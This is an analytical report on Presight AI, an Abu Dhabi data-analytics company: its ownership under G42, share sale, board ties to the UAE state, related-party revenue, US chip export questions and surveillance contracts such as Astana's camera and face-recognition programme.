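# Presight AI: its owners, leaders, government contracts and critics

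## What Presight is and who owns it

Presight AI Holding is a company in Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates (UAE), that sells data-analytics and artificial-intelligence systems, mostly to governments and state companies. Public bodies typically keep information such as camera footage, sensor readings, case files and financial records in many separate places. Presight's software combines this information and runs AI models over it so that officials can search all of it, watch events as they happen and decide what to do. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 owns most of Presight, whose shares trade on the Abu Dhabi Securities Exchange (ADX).

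Presight's annual report for 2025 lists a suite for police forces that combines analytics, computer vision (software that interprets images) and AI-assisted examination of digital evidence. Another product runs smart city programmes, which join cameras, sensors and public records so that a city can monitor and manage traffic, safety and services. Others handle emergency response and news monitoring. Presight says its clients and partners include Abu Dhabi Police, the UAE's public prosecution, media regulator and central bank, and public bodies in other countries, including Albania and Kazakhstan. It calls its products "sovereign AI", meaning that their data and operation stay under the client government's control. Revenue in 2025 was AED 3.03 billion, or about $825 million. "We're not really a B2B [business-to-business] company," the chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, said in an interview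 for The Circuit's *Presight’s data analytics help UAE’s biggest companies conquer AI fears*. He explained that Presight works on national platforms and with large state-owned enterprises.

### A company from 2022, a business from 2020

Sources differ on whether Presight was founded in 2020 or 2022. Mansoor Al Mansoori, its chairman at the time of the listing, spoke of "our inception in 2020" in G42's *Presight AI now listed on the Abu Dhabi Securities Exchange* (2023), and newspapers repeated the date. According to the directors' report for 2025, the company was "Founded in 2022".

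The later date is that of the legal entity, and the earlier date is that of the business inside it. Presight AI Holding was formed on 12 December 2022 as a public company in Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone. Presight's *Reports and consolidated financial statements* (2023) uses the subsidiaries' figures for any period before the holding company existed, which is why the new company could report revenue of $423 million for 2022 and $363 million for 2021. The subsidiaries had also built up $110 million in retained earnings by 1 January 2021, so they were trading in 2020 or earlier. Several still carried the name of their parent, G42, years later, such as G42 Smart Nation Technology Projects and G42 Analytics Technology Projects. G42 put these existing businesses under a new holding company and, three months later, offered the public a stake in it.

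### The share sale

Presight's shares began trading on ADX on 27 March 2023 (some sources wrongly say 2024). Three weeks earlier, Presight (2023) had announced an offer of 1,359,680,000 new shares, equal to 24.24% of the company after the sale. They sold for AED 1.34 each and raised AED 1.822 billion, or about $496 million. Because the shares were new, the money went to Presight and not to G42. Some press reports, including one from Zawya, called this a 32% stake because they divided the number of new shares by the smaller total that existed before the sale.

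One buyer, the Abu Dhabi conglomerate International Holding Company (IHC), had promised to invest before the offer opened. Sources differ on how much it bought. Zawya, citing IHC's filing, reported that it had taken 15% of the offering, as did Derhally in *Presight AI share price surges on Abu Dhabi debut*. But the shareholder table on Presight's website lists IHC with 841,302,000 shares, which is exactly 15% of the whole company and about 62% of the shares on offer.

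The published demand figures show that IHC took about 841 million shares, rather than 15% of the offering. According to G42, investors bid for 136 times the shares available, excluding IHC's commitment, and Derhally put total bids at AED 94.9 billion. If IHC took 841 million shares, about 518 million were left for everyone else, worth AED 695 million at the offer price. Total bids were about 136 times that amount. If IHC had taken only 15% of the offering, bids would have been about 61 times the value of the remaining shares.

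The figure of 136 times therefore applies only to the public's portion, which IHC's commitment had reduced to little more than a third of the offer. Bids came to about 52 times all the shares sold, which is still a great deal of demand.

Presight's shares opened at AED 3.52 on their first day of trading, the 163% rise over the offer price reported in headlines. They closed that day at AED 3.25, 143% above the offer price, which valued the company at roughly $5 billion. Presight also gives its market value at the end of 2025 as $5.0 billion, so investors who bought at the first day's close had gained almost nothing by then, apart from any dividends.

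### Who holds the shares now

Presight's annual report lists only the shareholders that held more than 5% at 31 December 2025. They were G42, with 68.4%, and International Tech Group – Sole Proprietorship LLC, with 15.00%. An undated table on Presight's website matches these figures and also covers the remaining shares.

| Holder | Shares | Stake | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 42 Holding | 3,836,119,400 | 68.4% | G42 |
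| International Tech Group | 841,302,000 | 15.0% | IHC |
| Matrix Holdco | 224,347,200 | 4.0% | ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company |
| All other investors | 706,911,400 | 12.6% | Institutions and the public |

International Tech Group is a wholly owned subsidiary of IHC, according to IHC's accounts for 2024 (International Holding Company, 2025). Its 15% stake is the one that IHC took in the share sale.

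ADNOC acquired its 4% of Presight in a 2024 deal over AIQ, a company that makes AI systems for the energy industry. Morgan Lewis, the law firm that advised Presight, gives the terms in *Presight AI Holding plc Partners with ADNOC and G42* (2024). G42 gave ADNOC the 4% in exchange for 11% of AIQ. That cut ADNOC's stake in AIQ from 60% to 49%, and Presight acquired the other 51%. The parties signed the deal on 1 May 2024 and completed it on 7 June. Since the 4% came from G42's own holding, Presight issued no new shares and the deal did not dilute its other investors.

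Presight did pay cash, though, and its 2024 accounts record AED 1.276 billion (about $347 million) for the acquisition, net of the cash that AIQ already held (Presight, 2025). Morgan Lewis put AIQ's value at over $1.4 billion, which would make 51% worth more than $700 million, about twice what Presight paid. That higher value comes from the share swap rather than a cash price, with the 4% of Presight valued at its market price that week. Even at the lower price, most of what Presight bought was goodwill, the part of a purchase price above the fair value of the assets a buyer can identify. Goodwill from AIQ stood at AED 1.1 billion at the end of 2025, or 16% of Presight's total assets.

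The deal also tied the three companies more closely. ADNOC now co-owns AIQ and holds shares in Presight, and ADNOC's chief executive, Sultan Al Jaber, has chaired Presight since May 2024.

G42 has since sold 118 million shares, about 2% of the company, to institutional investors at AED 3.12 each, reducing its holding from 70.5% to 68.4% in September 2025 (G42, 2025). G42 said it wanted a broader investor base and more shares in circulation as Presight prepared to join a FTSE index of emerging-market companies. It promised not to sell more for 180 days, so it has been free to sell again since around March 2026. The latest dated figures are still those for the end of 2025.

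If G42 held all the shares not sold in the public offer, it owned 75.76% of Presight after the listing and 71.76% after the AIQ swap. It held 70.5% just before the September 2025 sale, so on that assumption about 70 million shares, or 1.3% of the company, must have passed from G42 to other investors in some other way.

G42 still controls Presight and can win any simple-majority vote on its own. Together, G42, IHC and ADNOC hold 87.4% of the company. Outside investors hold the other 12.6%, up from 9.2% after the listing.

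### Who owns G42

Control of Presight therefore depends on who controls G42. G42 is a private company, and outsiders know its ownership mainly from press reports. The Circuit describes it as owned by Royal Group, the investment company of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, and backed by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024.

Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, chairs G42 and has also chaired IHC. He therefore has ties to both shareholders that Presight's annual report lists as holding more than 5%.

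This makes it hard to say whether G42 is a private or a state company. It formally belongs largely to a sheikh's investment firm, but the sheikh holds one of the most senior security posts in the government, and a state fund has also invested. American critics tend to call G42 UAE-controlled. The reported shareholdings alone don't establish that, but it is a reasonable description of who has power over the company.

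Peng Xiao runs G42 day to day. He was still its chief executive in July 2026, when *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reported that G42 had joined an industry group for open AI models.

### China and American chips

The US government cares who owns G42 because advanced AI runs on American-designed chips, which it does not want to reach China. Since October 2023, American exporters have needed licences to ship the most advanced chips to parts of the Middle East. Officials feared that Chinese buyers could obtain them through the region, and ThePrint reported in 2024 that G42, which has historic ties to China, was a particular concern.

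G42 responded by cutting those ties. Fortune (2023) reported in December 2023 that Xiao had announced the group would phase out purchases from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer that had supplied servers and other equipment for G42's data centres. According to press reports in early 2024, G42 was also selling its stakes in Chinese companies. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that G42 later removed Huawei equipment as part of the Microsoft deal and, in February 2026, built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres.

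In November 2025, the US government authorised exports of advanced AI chips to G42. Presight (2025) welcomed the decision the same week. Pramotedham called access to the chips a "game-changer" that would greatly expand Presight's computing capacity and let it offer faster and more sophisticated analytics. This was a forecast by an interested party, and Pramotedham did not say how many of the chips Presight would get to use.

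The US went further in July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, moved the UAE out of two groups of restricted countries and into a favoured one. G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 may now receive advanced chips without a licence. They are the only UAE commercial companies on the approved list, according to the law firm Steptoe. Presight is not on the list, so it could presumably benefit only through computing power that G42 supplies. The approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau acts, according to *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

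The new rule's treatment of G42 has drawn criticism in Washington. The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) objected that the rule favours a company with an alleged history of passing technology to China, while the bureau's own chief says enforcement is short of staff. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have raised the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. They point out that the UAE's national security adviser, who is also G42's chairman, backed an investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, and that the administration has since taken at least ten policy actions that benefit the UAE, including on chip access. The order of events is suggestive, but it does not prove that the investment bought the policies. Both complaints concern Presight only through its parent, G42.

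The April 2027 deadline may change who owns Presight. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the group to American companies, partly to maintain its supply of chips. Two days earlier, according to AGBI, Bloomberg had reported that G42 was also looking into raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Both plans were still at an early stage. If the majority sale went ahead and G42 kept its shares in Presight, American owners would indirectly control a company that handles police, media and central-bank systems for the UAE. Abu Dhabi seems very unlikely to agree to that without first moving Presight out of G42 or placing conditions on the sale.

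## Who runs Presight and how close they are to the state

Thomas Pramotedham, the chief executive, ran Esri Singapore before moving to the UAE. Esri Singapore sells the American company Esri's mapping software, which is used to analyse data by location. Presight describes Esri Singapore as a key contributor to Smart Nation, the Singapore government's programme for using digital technology in public services and city management. Presight names no particular project in his biography, so the size of that contribution is hard to judge. The work resembles what Presight sells, since a smart city programme also has to tie its data to places on a map.

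According to one profile, Pramotedham became chief executive in May 2021, about nineteen months before the holding company existed. If that is right, he was already running the business when it was a set of G42 subsidiaries. He did not join the board until May 2024, under the name Thana Pramotedham, and in 2025 he was its only executive member. He also sits on the boards of AIQ and of a joint venture with Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund.

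In his letter to shareholders for 2025, Pramotedham wrote that countries differ but that "governments are seeking sovereign and responsible AI at scale". He favoured practical uses over novelty and warned of the temptation to "chase every new model or infrastructure trend". As evidence of demand, he cited the growth in foreign revenue from 1% of the total in the first year after the listing to 38.5% in 2025. Presight can clearly sell abroad, but the figures don't show why its customers bought.

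Several other executives have worked in fields close to those of Presight's clients. Adel Alsharji, the chief operating officer, worked on financial intelligence (tracing suspicious money) in the civil service and specialises in technology to combat money laundering and corruption. Ram Meyoor, the chief financial officer, held senior finance posts at Motorola Solutions, which supplies radio and video systems to police forces. Xiaodong Zhou, the chief technology officer, worked on business-analytics software at the American company MicroStrategy. Nick Clements, the head of marketing, came from G42.

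Until recently, Presight's staff also had a formal tie to G42. Presight spent AED 379 million on staff in 2024, all of it on people whose legal sponsor as employer was another company under G42's control, according to its *Reports and consolidated financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2025*. In 2025 such employees accounted for only AED 74 million of the AED 536 million spent on staff, so Presight appears to now employ most of its staff directly.

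### The board under Sultan Al Jaber

Al Jaber became chairman in May 2024, as Presight was completing the AIQ deal with ADNOC, which he runs. Mansoor Al Mansoori, who had chaired Presight through its listing, became vice chairman. In Presight's (2024) announcement, Pramotedham said the appointments gave the company "huge impetus for growth".

The board had seven members. The table lists their status and main posts, as given in Presight's 2025 annual report, and shows who remained after the April 2026 election.

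| Director | Status in 2025 | Main posts, current and former | Still listed after April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sultan Al Jaber, chairman | Non-executive | Federal minister of industry and advanced technology; head of ADNOC; chairman of Masdar, a renewable-energy company | No |
| Mansoor Al Mansoori, vice chairman | Non-executive | Member of the Abu Dhabi Executive Council; chairman of the emirate's health department; chief executive of G42 International | Yes |
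| Hamda Almheiri | Independent | Executive director at ADQ, a state investment company; director of Etihad Airways | Yes |
| Abdulla Alrashdi | Independent | Chief executive of Tamouh Healthcare; formerly at Abu Dhabi Police and in the federal government | Yes |
| Suhail Bin Tarraf | Independent | Former executive at First Abu Dhabi Bank and Emirates Islamic Bank | No |
| Kiril Evtimov | Non-executive | Former chief executive of Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary | No |
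| Thomas Pramotedham | Executive | Chief executive of Presight; director of AIQ | Yes |

Al Jaber's other roles overlapped most with Presight's business. Presight lists ADNOC, Masdar and his own ministry as partners. He ran ADNOC, which part-owns AIQ and uses its software, and chaired Presight, AIQ's majority owner. AIQ's 2025 revenue was AED 838 million, equal to more than a quarter of Presight's total. His roles at ADNOC and Presight may have helped the two companies cooperate, but they also gave him duties to both sides whenever the companies negotiated a price.

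Al Mansoori, Presight's vice chairman, links G42 to the government of Abu Dhabi. He sits on the Executive Council, in effect the emirate's cabinet, and works at G42 International to help the group's companies expand abroad faster, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mansoor Al Mansoori*. He was previously G42's chief operating officer. Before that, from 2015 to 2020, he ran the National Media Council, a federal body, according to the Milken Institute's *His Excellency Mansoor Ibrahim Al Mansoori*. Presight now supplies software to the UAE Media Council, so he had government experience in a field the company serves.

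The board met four times in 2025 and delegated some of its work to committees. Almheiri chaired the audit and risk committee, which oversees the accounts and internal controls. The committee's other director was Bin Tarraf, and both were classed as independent. The third member, Ahmed Alahmadi, was not a director. Presight paid its auditor, Deloitte, only for the audit, which removes one common reason for an auditor to go easy on a client.

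The executive committee had no independent members. Al Mansoori chaired it, and the other members were Evtimov and Pramotedham. In November 2025 the board abolished a separate investment committee and gave its powers to the executive committee. Evtimov also chaired the nominations and pay committee, although Almheiri and Alrashdi were members.

### The board elected in April 2026

All seven board seats came up for election in 2026, for terms due to run from March 2026 to March 2029, according to Presight's *Nomination Application Form for Membership of the Board of Directors*. Presight first called the shareholders' meeting for 11 March but held it on 20 April. The company's website then listed Al Mansoori, Sultan AlDhaheri, Almheiri, Alrashdi, Ismail Abdulla, Bashar Alrosan and Pramotedham as directors.

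The new board elected a chairman and a vice chairman the same afternoon, according to FinancialReports' *Presight AI Holding PLC*, an index of company filings. The index doesn't name them, and Presight lists its directors without titles. Al Mansoori is first on that list, but this doesn't establish that he is chairman.

Presight's website gives no reason for Al Jaber's departure. Every seat was up for election, so he may have left by not standing again, rather than by resigning or being removed. His departure means that the head of ADNOC no longer chairs AIQ's majority owner.

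The three newcomers are harder to judge because the website has no biographies and does not say which directors are independent. It gives AlDhaheri the title "His Excellency", which the UAE uses for ministers and other senior officials, but does not name a post. The board met again on 12 May to approve the first-quarter results, and FinancialReports records no change of directors at that meeting.

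The number of board committees is also unclear. At its April meeting the board appointed members to the audit and nomination committees. The website describes a third, for investment and finance, although the previous board had abolished its investment committee five months earlier. Either the new board has revived it or that part of the website is out of date.

### Government backing and independence

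Presight presents its closeness to government as an advantage. It lists "Strategic Government Backing" first among the five strengths it advertises to investors, and says its position as a "trusted national partner" in the UAE gives it credibility and access abroad. This is a reasonable commercial argument, since a government choosing a company to handle its police records may well prefer one that another government already trusts, and directors who have run public bodies know how officials buy.

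But the same closeness makes the board a weaker check on the company's owners and main customers. Only three of the seven directors in 2025 were classed as independent, too few to outvote the others. Independent status usually means that a director has no job or significant business tie with the company or its controlling shareholder. It doesn't require independence from the state, which most of Presight's customers are part of.

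Almheiri, for example, managed government relations for ADQ, which the Abu Dhabi government owns, and had earlier held senior posts at the emirate's Executive Council. Alrashdi had worked at the headquarters of Abu Dhabi Police, now a Presight client. Bin Tarraf was the least connected to the state, since his biography describes a banking career and includes no government post. He is also the only one of the three to leave the board in 2026.

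Presight states in its audited accounts that an entity belonging to the Abu Dhabi government owns part of its parent, G42, but does not name the entity or give the size of the stake. Almheiri's employer and G42 therefore had an owner in common. These ties do not show that any director put G42 or the state ahead of Presight's other shareholders. But those shareholders rely on the board to object when interests conflict, and some directors would have had to object to their own employer or its owner.

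Shareholders outside G42 have little power to change this by voting. A meeting needs holders of at least 50% of the shares to attend, and G42 can meet that requirement alone with its 68.4%. Anyone who met the legal conditions could apply to stand for the board in 2026, but G42 can choose all seven directors if shareholders vote on each seat separately and a simple majority decides.

Some companies use cumulative voting instead, which helps smaller shareholders. With seven seats to fill, each share carries seven votes, and its owner can give them all to one candidate. Anyone with more than an eighth of the votes (12.5%) is certain of a seat, because no more than seven candidates can each get that many. Presight's invitation to the meeting doesn't specify a method. Under cumulative voting, if every shareholder voted, G42 could still guarantee itself five seats and IHC, with 15%, one. ADNOC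 and the remaining investors could together secure the last. G42 would have a majority on the board under either method, and even the independent directors would mostly owe their seats to its votes.

### Business with the owner and the state

G42 and the state are also Presight's main source of business. In 2025, 77% of its revenue came from related parties, the accounting term for people or companies tied to the reporting company by ownership or control. For Presight, these include G42, other large shareholders, the Abu Dhabi government and companies that any of them control.

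| AED million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 2,213 | 3,030 |
| Revenue from related parties | 1,863 | 2,336 |
| Related parties' share of revenue | 84% | 77% |
| Revenue from all other customers | 350 | 694 |
| Subcontracting and project supplies bought from related parties | 403 | 494 |
| Support services and staff bought from related parties | 32 | 66 |
| Grant from G42 | 61 | 78 |

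Presight doesn't disclose how much of the AED 2.34 billion came from G42's companies and how much from the government. IAS 24, the international accounting standard on related parties, lets companies with such government ties omit most details of their dealings with that government and its other companies, and Presight uses this exemption. Presight's wording leaves some doubt about whether the total includes every sale to an Abu Dhabi state body. If it doesn't, the combined share of G42 and the state is higher than the table shows.

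The total may also exclude federal bodies such as the central bank, because Presight reports a related-party relationship with the government of Abu Dhabi but not with the federal government. The state's full share of the business is therefore unknown, but it must be large, since Presight "mainly deals with government entities as customers", according to its accounts.

Presight is becoming less dependent on related parties, and its revenue from other customers almost doubled in 2025. But foreign growth contributed less to this than the headline figures suggest. Even if all AED 1,862 million of Presight's UAE revenue came from related parties, they must also have provided at least AED 474 million, or 41%, of its foreign revenue. The accounts don't identify these customers. One possibility is that a G42 company signed contracts with foreign governments and passed the work to Presight.

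Presight also buys from related parties, which received a third of its spending on subcontractors and project supplies in 2025. G42's grant, which reimbursed Presight for infrastructure upgrades, was equal to about 10% of its profit before tax. At the end of the year, related parties owed AED 662 million of the AED 810 million in customers' unpaid bills. Almost a third of the AED 810 million was more than 90 days overdue, but Presight considers the risk of default very low because its customers are mostly governments.

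Because Presight trades so much with connected companies, the prices matter to its other shareholders. If Presight charged G42's companies too little or paid them too much, G42 would gain at the other shareholders' expense. Mispricing in the other direction would make Presight look more profitable than it is. According to the accounts, Presight's management approves the prices and the parties trade at "mutually agreed rates". Those may be market rates, but the accounts contain no figures that would let an outsider check. The audit and risk committee is much better placed to check, but Presight's website doesn't list which of the new directors sit on it.

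## Presight's case for its work: systems that governments control

Presight argues that governments want to use AI in sensitive work such as policing and banking, but don't want to give an outside company control of their data. It therefore offers to build its software into the client's own systems. According to its 2025 annual report, the products can run in a cloud, on the client's own servers or on "air-gapped" computers, which have no connection to outside networks. Presight also promises to train local staff. In 2025 it opened an office in Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan, and built a local team of more than 55 people.

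The argument has some merit, because a police force that keeps its case files on a foreign company's servers depends on that company and on the laws of its home country. Running the same software on its own machines removes much of that risk. But a government can hold all its data at home and still be unable to change or replace the software without its supplier. Presight's pitch to investors relies on this dependence. It describes its products as "deeply embedded" in the institutions that use them, which creates "strong barriers to entry for competitors". Those barriers also make it harder for a client to leave.

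Astana had this problem with an earlier supplier, according to Kiselyov (2026) in *Мозги навынос*, an article in the Kazakh newspaper Vremya. A private consortium built the Sergek camera network under a 2017 contract, and the city reimbursed its costs, including those of writing software. When the contract ended in 2025, the city sued for the rights to the 45 programs behind the cameras. It lost, then lost the appeal. Two people linked to the contractor held the exclusive rights, and the court ruled that the city had only covered costs and had not commissioned the software. Presight was not involved in the dispute, but Astana's position when Presight's own contract ends will also depend on who owns the software and what the licence allows.

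### From camera to official

Astana's smart city programme, for example, first brings separate sources of information together. El.kz's *How Smart City project implemented in Astana* (2025) lists more than 15 city and national systems that the control centre was to combine, including video, transport, utilities, healthcare and education. Presight supplies two main pieces of software, according to The Astana Times' *Astana Advances Smart City Project to Strengthen Public Safety*. One is a physical security information management system, which gathers alarms, sensors and camera feeds on one screen. The other, VideoBrain, analyses the video.

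The software then looks for events such as smoke or a person falling, and alerts an operator when it finds one. The operator checks the picture and, if the event is real, contacts the right service. The control centre links 18 services around the clock, and the system records what each did and when.

Vremya published *За кулисами Smart City* (2026) after Presight and the city invited the newspaper to see the project. The article gives two examples. On 9 July a passer-by collapsed in the street. The software flagged the fall, and an operator confirmed it and called an ambulance without waiting for a witness to phone. In early May a sensor at a pumping station recorded a sharp drop in water pressure. The platform located the reading on a map, a camera confirmed that a junction was flooding, and dispatchers sent a nearby crew. The second case better supports combining systems, because the sensor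 detected the leak and the camera showed where the water was going.

Officials stress that people make the final decisions. Dinara Makisheva, a police lieutenant colonel, told Kazakhstanskaya Pravda (*Умный город*, 2026) that false alarms can happen, especially in bad weather or dense crowds, and that an officer therefore checks every alert. The protection this gives depends on how many alerts each officer has to judge and how many are false.

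### The products and the clients at home

Presight sells several products built on the same idea. The AI-Policing Suite is modular and covers live public safety and investigations. The Intelli Platform runs smart city programmes and is designed to predict problems as well as report them. LifeSaver manages emergencies from the first response to recovery.

Presight's system for the UAE Media Council, the country's media regulator, checks material before publication. In Presight's annual report, the council's secretary general, Mohammed Saeed Al Shehhi, says the aim is to ensure that this material meets the country's legal, ethical and cultural standards. This is censorship in the ordinary sense, since a state body screens what people may publish, and the software should let it screen more. The report does not explain who makes the decision after the software flags an item, or whether a publisher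 can appeal.

The media platform also shows a limit of the sovereign AI argument. Government control of a system protects the government from its supplier and from foreign states, but it does not protect citizens from the government.

Presight also lists Abu Dhabi Police as a client, works with the UAE's Public Prosecution to modernise how cases move through the justice system, and has a partnership with the country's central bank to build financial-market infrastructure. Through AIQ, it supplies ADNOC with ENERGYai, a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps with limited supervision) for oil and gas production. The annual report describes all these projects favourably but gives no contract values for them and few measured results, so Presight's work in Astana is a better test of what it delivers.

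### Astana: the contract and the money

Presight signed a memorandum of understanding with Astana's city administration in July 2023. A contract worth $190 million over six years followed in February 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *Presight secures $190 million Smart City deal with Astana*. Presight says Kazakh companies will do 60% of the work.

Astana chose Presight through direct negotiations, without competing bids, according to Zhulmukhametova's *UAE Company to Oversee Astana’s Sergek Surveillance Network*. An official told the city council that the private partner would finance the whole project, investing 53 billion tenge (about $99 million), and that the city would pay nothing until the work was complete.

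But Astana has promised to pay more than 93 billion tenge by 2030, including 53 billion to repay the initial investment, according to Kiselyov (2026) in *Комплекс неполноценности*. At exchange rates from 2025 and 2026, 93 billion tenge is between $174 million and $190 million, so the $190 million contract value is probably what the city will pay over the life of the deal. The roughly 40 billion tenge beyond the repayment presumably covers running the system and the partner's fee.

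### Cameras, faces and a supercomputer

Officials have given inconsistent figures for the number of cameras. The council approved a system with 22,000. In August 2025 The Astana Times reported that more than 22,000 were already connected to the police operations centre, yet in October the mayor, Zhenis Kasymbek, promised 22,000 new ones by the end of the year. Police put the connected total at more than 60,000 in June 2026. According to Kiselyov, the contract requires Presight to supply 18,000 cameras on top of the 13,000 the city already had, so many of the 60,000 must come from elsewhere. The eventual goal is more than 100,000.

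The figures for roadside traffic units are clearer. The city already had about 700, according to Tengrinews' *AI to monitor public and road safety in Astana*, and the council approved a total of 1,202. Presight's contract calls for 502, the difference between the two.

The system includes face recognition. According to Volkov's *Astana to Install 22,000 Cameras by 2025's End*, the mayor said that the new cameras "can identify people and vehicle license plates". El.kz lists facial and behavioural recognition among more than 35 types of video analysis. Police use face matching to find missing and wanted people, and the software can flag crowds and signs of conflict. Residents cannot easily avoid face recognition, because Kazakh law now bans clothing that interferes with it in public places. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Kazakhstan's AI Integration in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that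 the ban has medical and professional exceptions but no religious one.

Presight also helped Kazakhstan's digital ministry develop the country's first national supercomputer, which opened in July 2025, according to Zawya's *Kazakhstan unveils first national supercomputer in strategic partnership with Presight*. Maksat Koshumbayev, who runs Presight's Kazakh subsidiary, said that putting the city's data in one place would allow it to make full use of the machine. Presight says the supercomputer ranked among the world's top 100 at its launch and was the largest in Eurasia. It can only have been the largest in a much smaller region, since Japan and Germany both had far larger machines.

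### What officials report, and what critics ask

Presight (2026) announced in April that it had shown Kazakhstan's president the Astana platform and a "sovereign data center" for the city's systems. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Discussed Cooperation in the Development of AI Infrastructure* later described the project, prematurely, as "implemented". In October, the people carrying out the project told Vremya that system tests and some certificates were still in progress, although they had completed the legally required information-security checks.

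The city's head of digital services, Berik Akhmetov, said the centre had handled more than 2,500 incidents in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a day. Passing on information about an incident used to take 10 minutes on average, he said, and now happens in real time. That could matter a great deal in a fire, but the figure measures only how quickly a message reaches the emergency services, and not how quickly help arrives, which matters more to people in trouble.

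Complaints about uncollected rubbish reportedly fell from 200 a week to one or two, but Vremya points out that the city's waste-tracking system predates the current platform. By July, cameras and patrols in a pilot in the Saryarka district had produced about 1,000 reports of offences such as littering and drinking in prohibited places. So the city uses video analysis to enforce minor rules as well as to respond to emergencies. Police hope to solve half of street crimes with the help of cameras, up from about a third.

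Local critics have asked where the money went. The mayor said in December 2025 that Presight "has invested" 53 billion tenge. Kiselyov wants proof, and found that Presight's Kazakh subsidiary had paid only 770 million tenge in taxes and other contributions since 2024, more than half of it linked to wages. The tax figure is weak evidence against the mayor's claim, because a company can spend heavily on equipment and still pay little tax, and Kiselyov does not say that the investment never happened. His stronger question is what documents the city will use to confirm the sum before repaying it. He also asks how much of the money created something new, since the city gave Presight 13,000 cameras that the public had already paid for.

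Kiselyov also criticizes the equipment. He found no public record that the project's roadside device, the TRC 1015, had passed the required conformity checks, and the only production address he found was an office tower. He reports that the network uses cameras from the Chinese manufacturer Dahua, and that the cameras the city handed over run Macroscop, a Russian program. Some of this equipment probably came with the old system, but it still weakens the claim to sovereignty, because a city's control of its video also depends on whether outsiders can get into the cameras. Kiselyov cites a recent case in which one hacker reached 14,500 Dahua cameras. That is a good reason to test Astana's cameras, though it isn't evidence that anyone has broken into them.

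Presight responded by inviting Vremya for a tour. Koshumbayev told the newspaper that the project was transparent and that the city could see the results of the investment for itself. The tour reasonably addressed doubts about whether the system worked, but it did not cover the project's accounts, so Kiselyov's questions about the 53 billion tenge remain unanswered.

Residents have also raised concerns about their personal data. The city says it will operate strictly within the law and cites a survey in which 91% of respondents supported centralised cameras with AI. But the city ran the survey through its own Smart City app, whose users probably like the project more than most residents do. The promise to follow the law also offers limited protection. Kazakhstan passed a general AI law in November 2025, but as of July 2026 it had no specific rules for AI in criminal investigations, according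 to the Blavatnik School of Government.

A case at Almaty airport shows why such rules matter. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that police stopped Sanzhar Boqaev, a political blogger, after a face-recognition system matched him to a database entry marked "civil activist". The interior ministry said the system had confused him with someone else, which he disputes. Target AI, not Presight, supplied the system, but any system of this kind could have the same weakness. An officer who checks each alert can catch a mistaken match, but can't protect someone who should never have been on the list.

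### Contracts and intentions elsewhere

Presight says it has a presence in more than 17 countries, but its announcements mix paid work with plans. A memorandum of understanding records an intention to work together and usually doesn't commit anyone to pay. The Astana memorandum led to a contract after 19 months, but investors shouldn't count such documents as sales. The table groups the main foreign markets by the evidence in the 2025 annual report and the coverage of the Astana deal.

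| Country | What Presight reports | Evidence of paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Astana programme, supercomputer, research lab | $190 million city contract; named as a source of revenue growth |
| Jordan | New office; work on digital government and health | Named as a source of revenue growth |
| Albania | National smart city programme | Named as a source of revenue growth |
| Uganda | Signed agreement with the national IT authority | No value given |
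| Malaysia | Support for the government's AI initiative | No contract or value given |
| Azerbaijan | Collaboration on AI in education and public services | No contract or value given |

Some of the annual report's "success stories" are at an even earlier stage. One is a quotation from an executive at Dow Jones, the American publisher and data company, who says only that "discussions with Presight" could prove important.

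### Growth, costs and backlog

The accounts show real foreign demand. Presight's revenue rose 37% in 2025, and the foreign share rose from 23% to 38.5%. Foreign sales produced about four-fifths of the growth, although at least two-fifths of foreign revenue came from connected companies. Sales in the UAE grew by only about 9%, and AIQ, which Presight owned for all of 2025 but only part of 2024, may account for all of that increase.

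The accounts give less support to Presight's claim that its business is "highly scalable". The company says it can reuse its platforms from one country to the next instead of building each system from scratch. If so, costs should grow more slowly than revenue. But in 2025 direct costs grew by 48%, faster than revenue, and gross profit fell from 42.5% of revenue to 37.8%. Margins may improve, since new markets often cost more at first.

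Presight's backlog, the value of signed contracts not yet counted as revenue, was AED 3.4 billion at the end of 2025, 13% more than a year earlier. Sales grew faster than the backlog, which went from about 16 months of that year's revenue at the end of 2024 to slightly more than 12 months at the end of 2025. Presight still has to win large new orders every year to keep growing.

### Revenue that Presight has not yet billed

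Deloitte, Presight's auditor, gave particular attention to AED 1.84 billion of revenue that Presight had counted but not yet billed. Such sums, called contract assets, arise because a company can count revenue as work on a long project progresses, even if the contract only lets it bill later.

Suppose a client agrees to pay AED 100 million for a system that Presight expects to cost AED 60 million to build. Once Presight has spent AED 30 million, it can count half the price, AED 50 million, as revenue. If it has billed only AED 20 million by then, the other AED 30 million is a contract asset. The calculation depends on the cost estimate. If the actual cost will be AED 75 million, the work is only 40% complete, and Presight should have counted AED 40 million.

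Deloitte treated revenue as a "key audit matter", one of the most significant issues in its audit, because the sums were large and relied on management's judgement. Auditing standards also require auditors to presume a risk of fraud in revenue on every audit. Deloitte checked a sample of contracts and estimates and gave the accounts a clean opinion. The designation does not mean that Deloitte found an error or that clients won't pay.

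This means Presight had yet to receive much of its reported profit in cash. The balance sheet shows contract assets of AED 1.75 billion, slightly less than Deloitte's figure, perhaps because the balance sheet deducts an allowance for losses. These assets grew by 51% in 2025, again faster than revenue. The part Presight classes as long-term rose from AED 40 million to AED 377 million. Contracts like Astana's, where the client pays only after completion, would have this effect.

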